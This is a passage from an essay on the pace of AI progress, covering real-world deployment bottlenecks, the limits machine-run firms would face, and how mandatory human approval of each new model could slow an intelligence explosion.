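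Companies also learn from how their products perform in use. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, whose developers had to spend years gathering experience on real roads because tests seldom reveal rare dangers. AI can practise mathematics and coding without customers, so it might far surpass people in those fields long before it surpasses them in medicine or diplomacy.

Firms run entirely by machines could avoid some of these delays. They would have no employees to retrain, just as a new factory had no old shafts to remove. But they would still need customers, bank accounts and legal permission to operate. Supply can easily grow faster than demand, as it did in the app stores, where developers published more apps but people didn't use apps more. Machine-run firms could get around this by trading mostly with one another, for example in chips, electricity and robots, but they would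 then need control of mines, land and power stations that people now own.

People inside an AI company could also insist on making the important decisions themselves. Suppose that each improved model makes AI 5% more capable, and that a person has to approve it before work on the next one can start. If approval takes a week, 52 rounds fit in a year, and capability still rises almost 13-fold. If approval takes a year, capability needs about 14 years to double. Careful human approval could therefore slow growth so much that it no longer counted as an intelligence explosion, but only if every company able to skip the wait followed the same rule.
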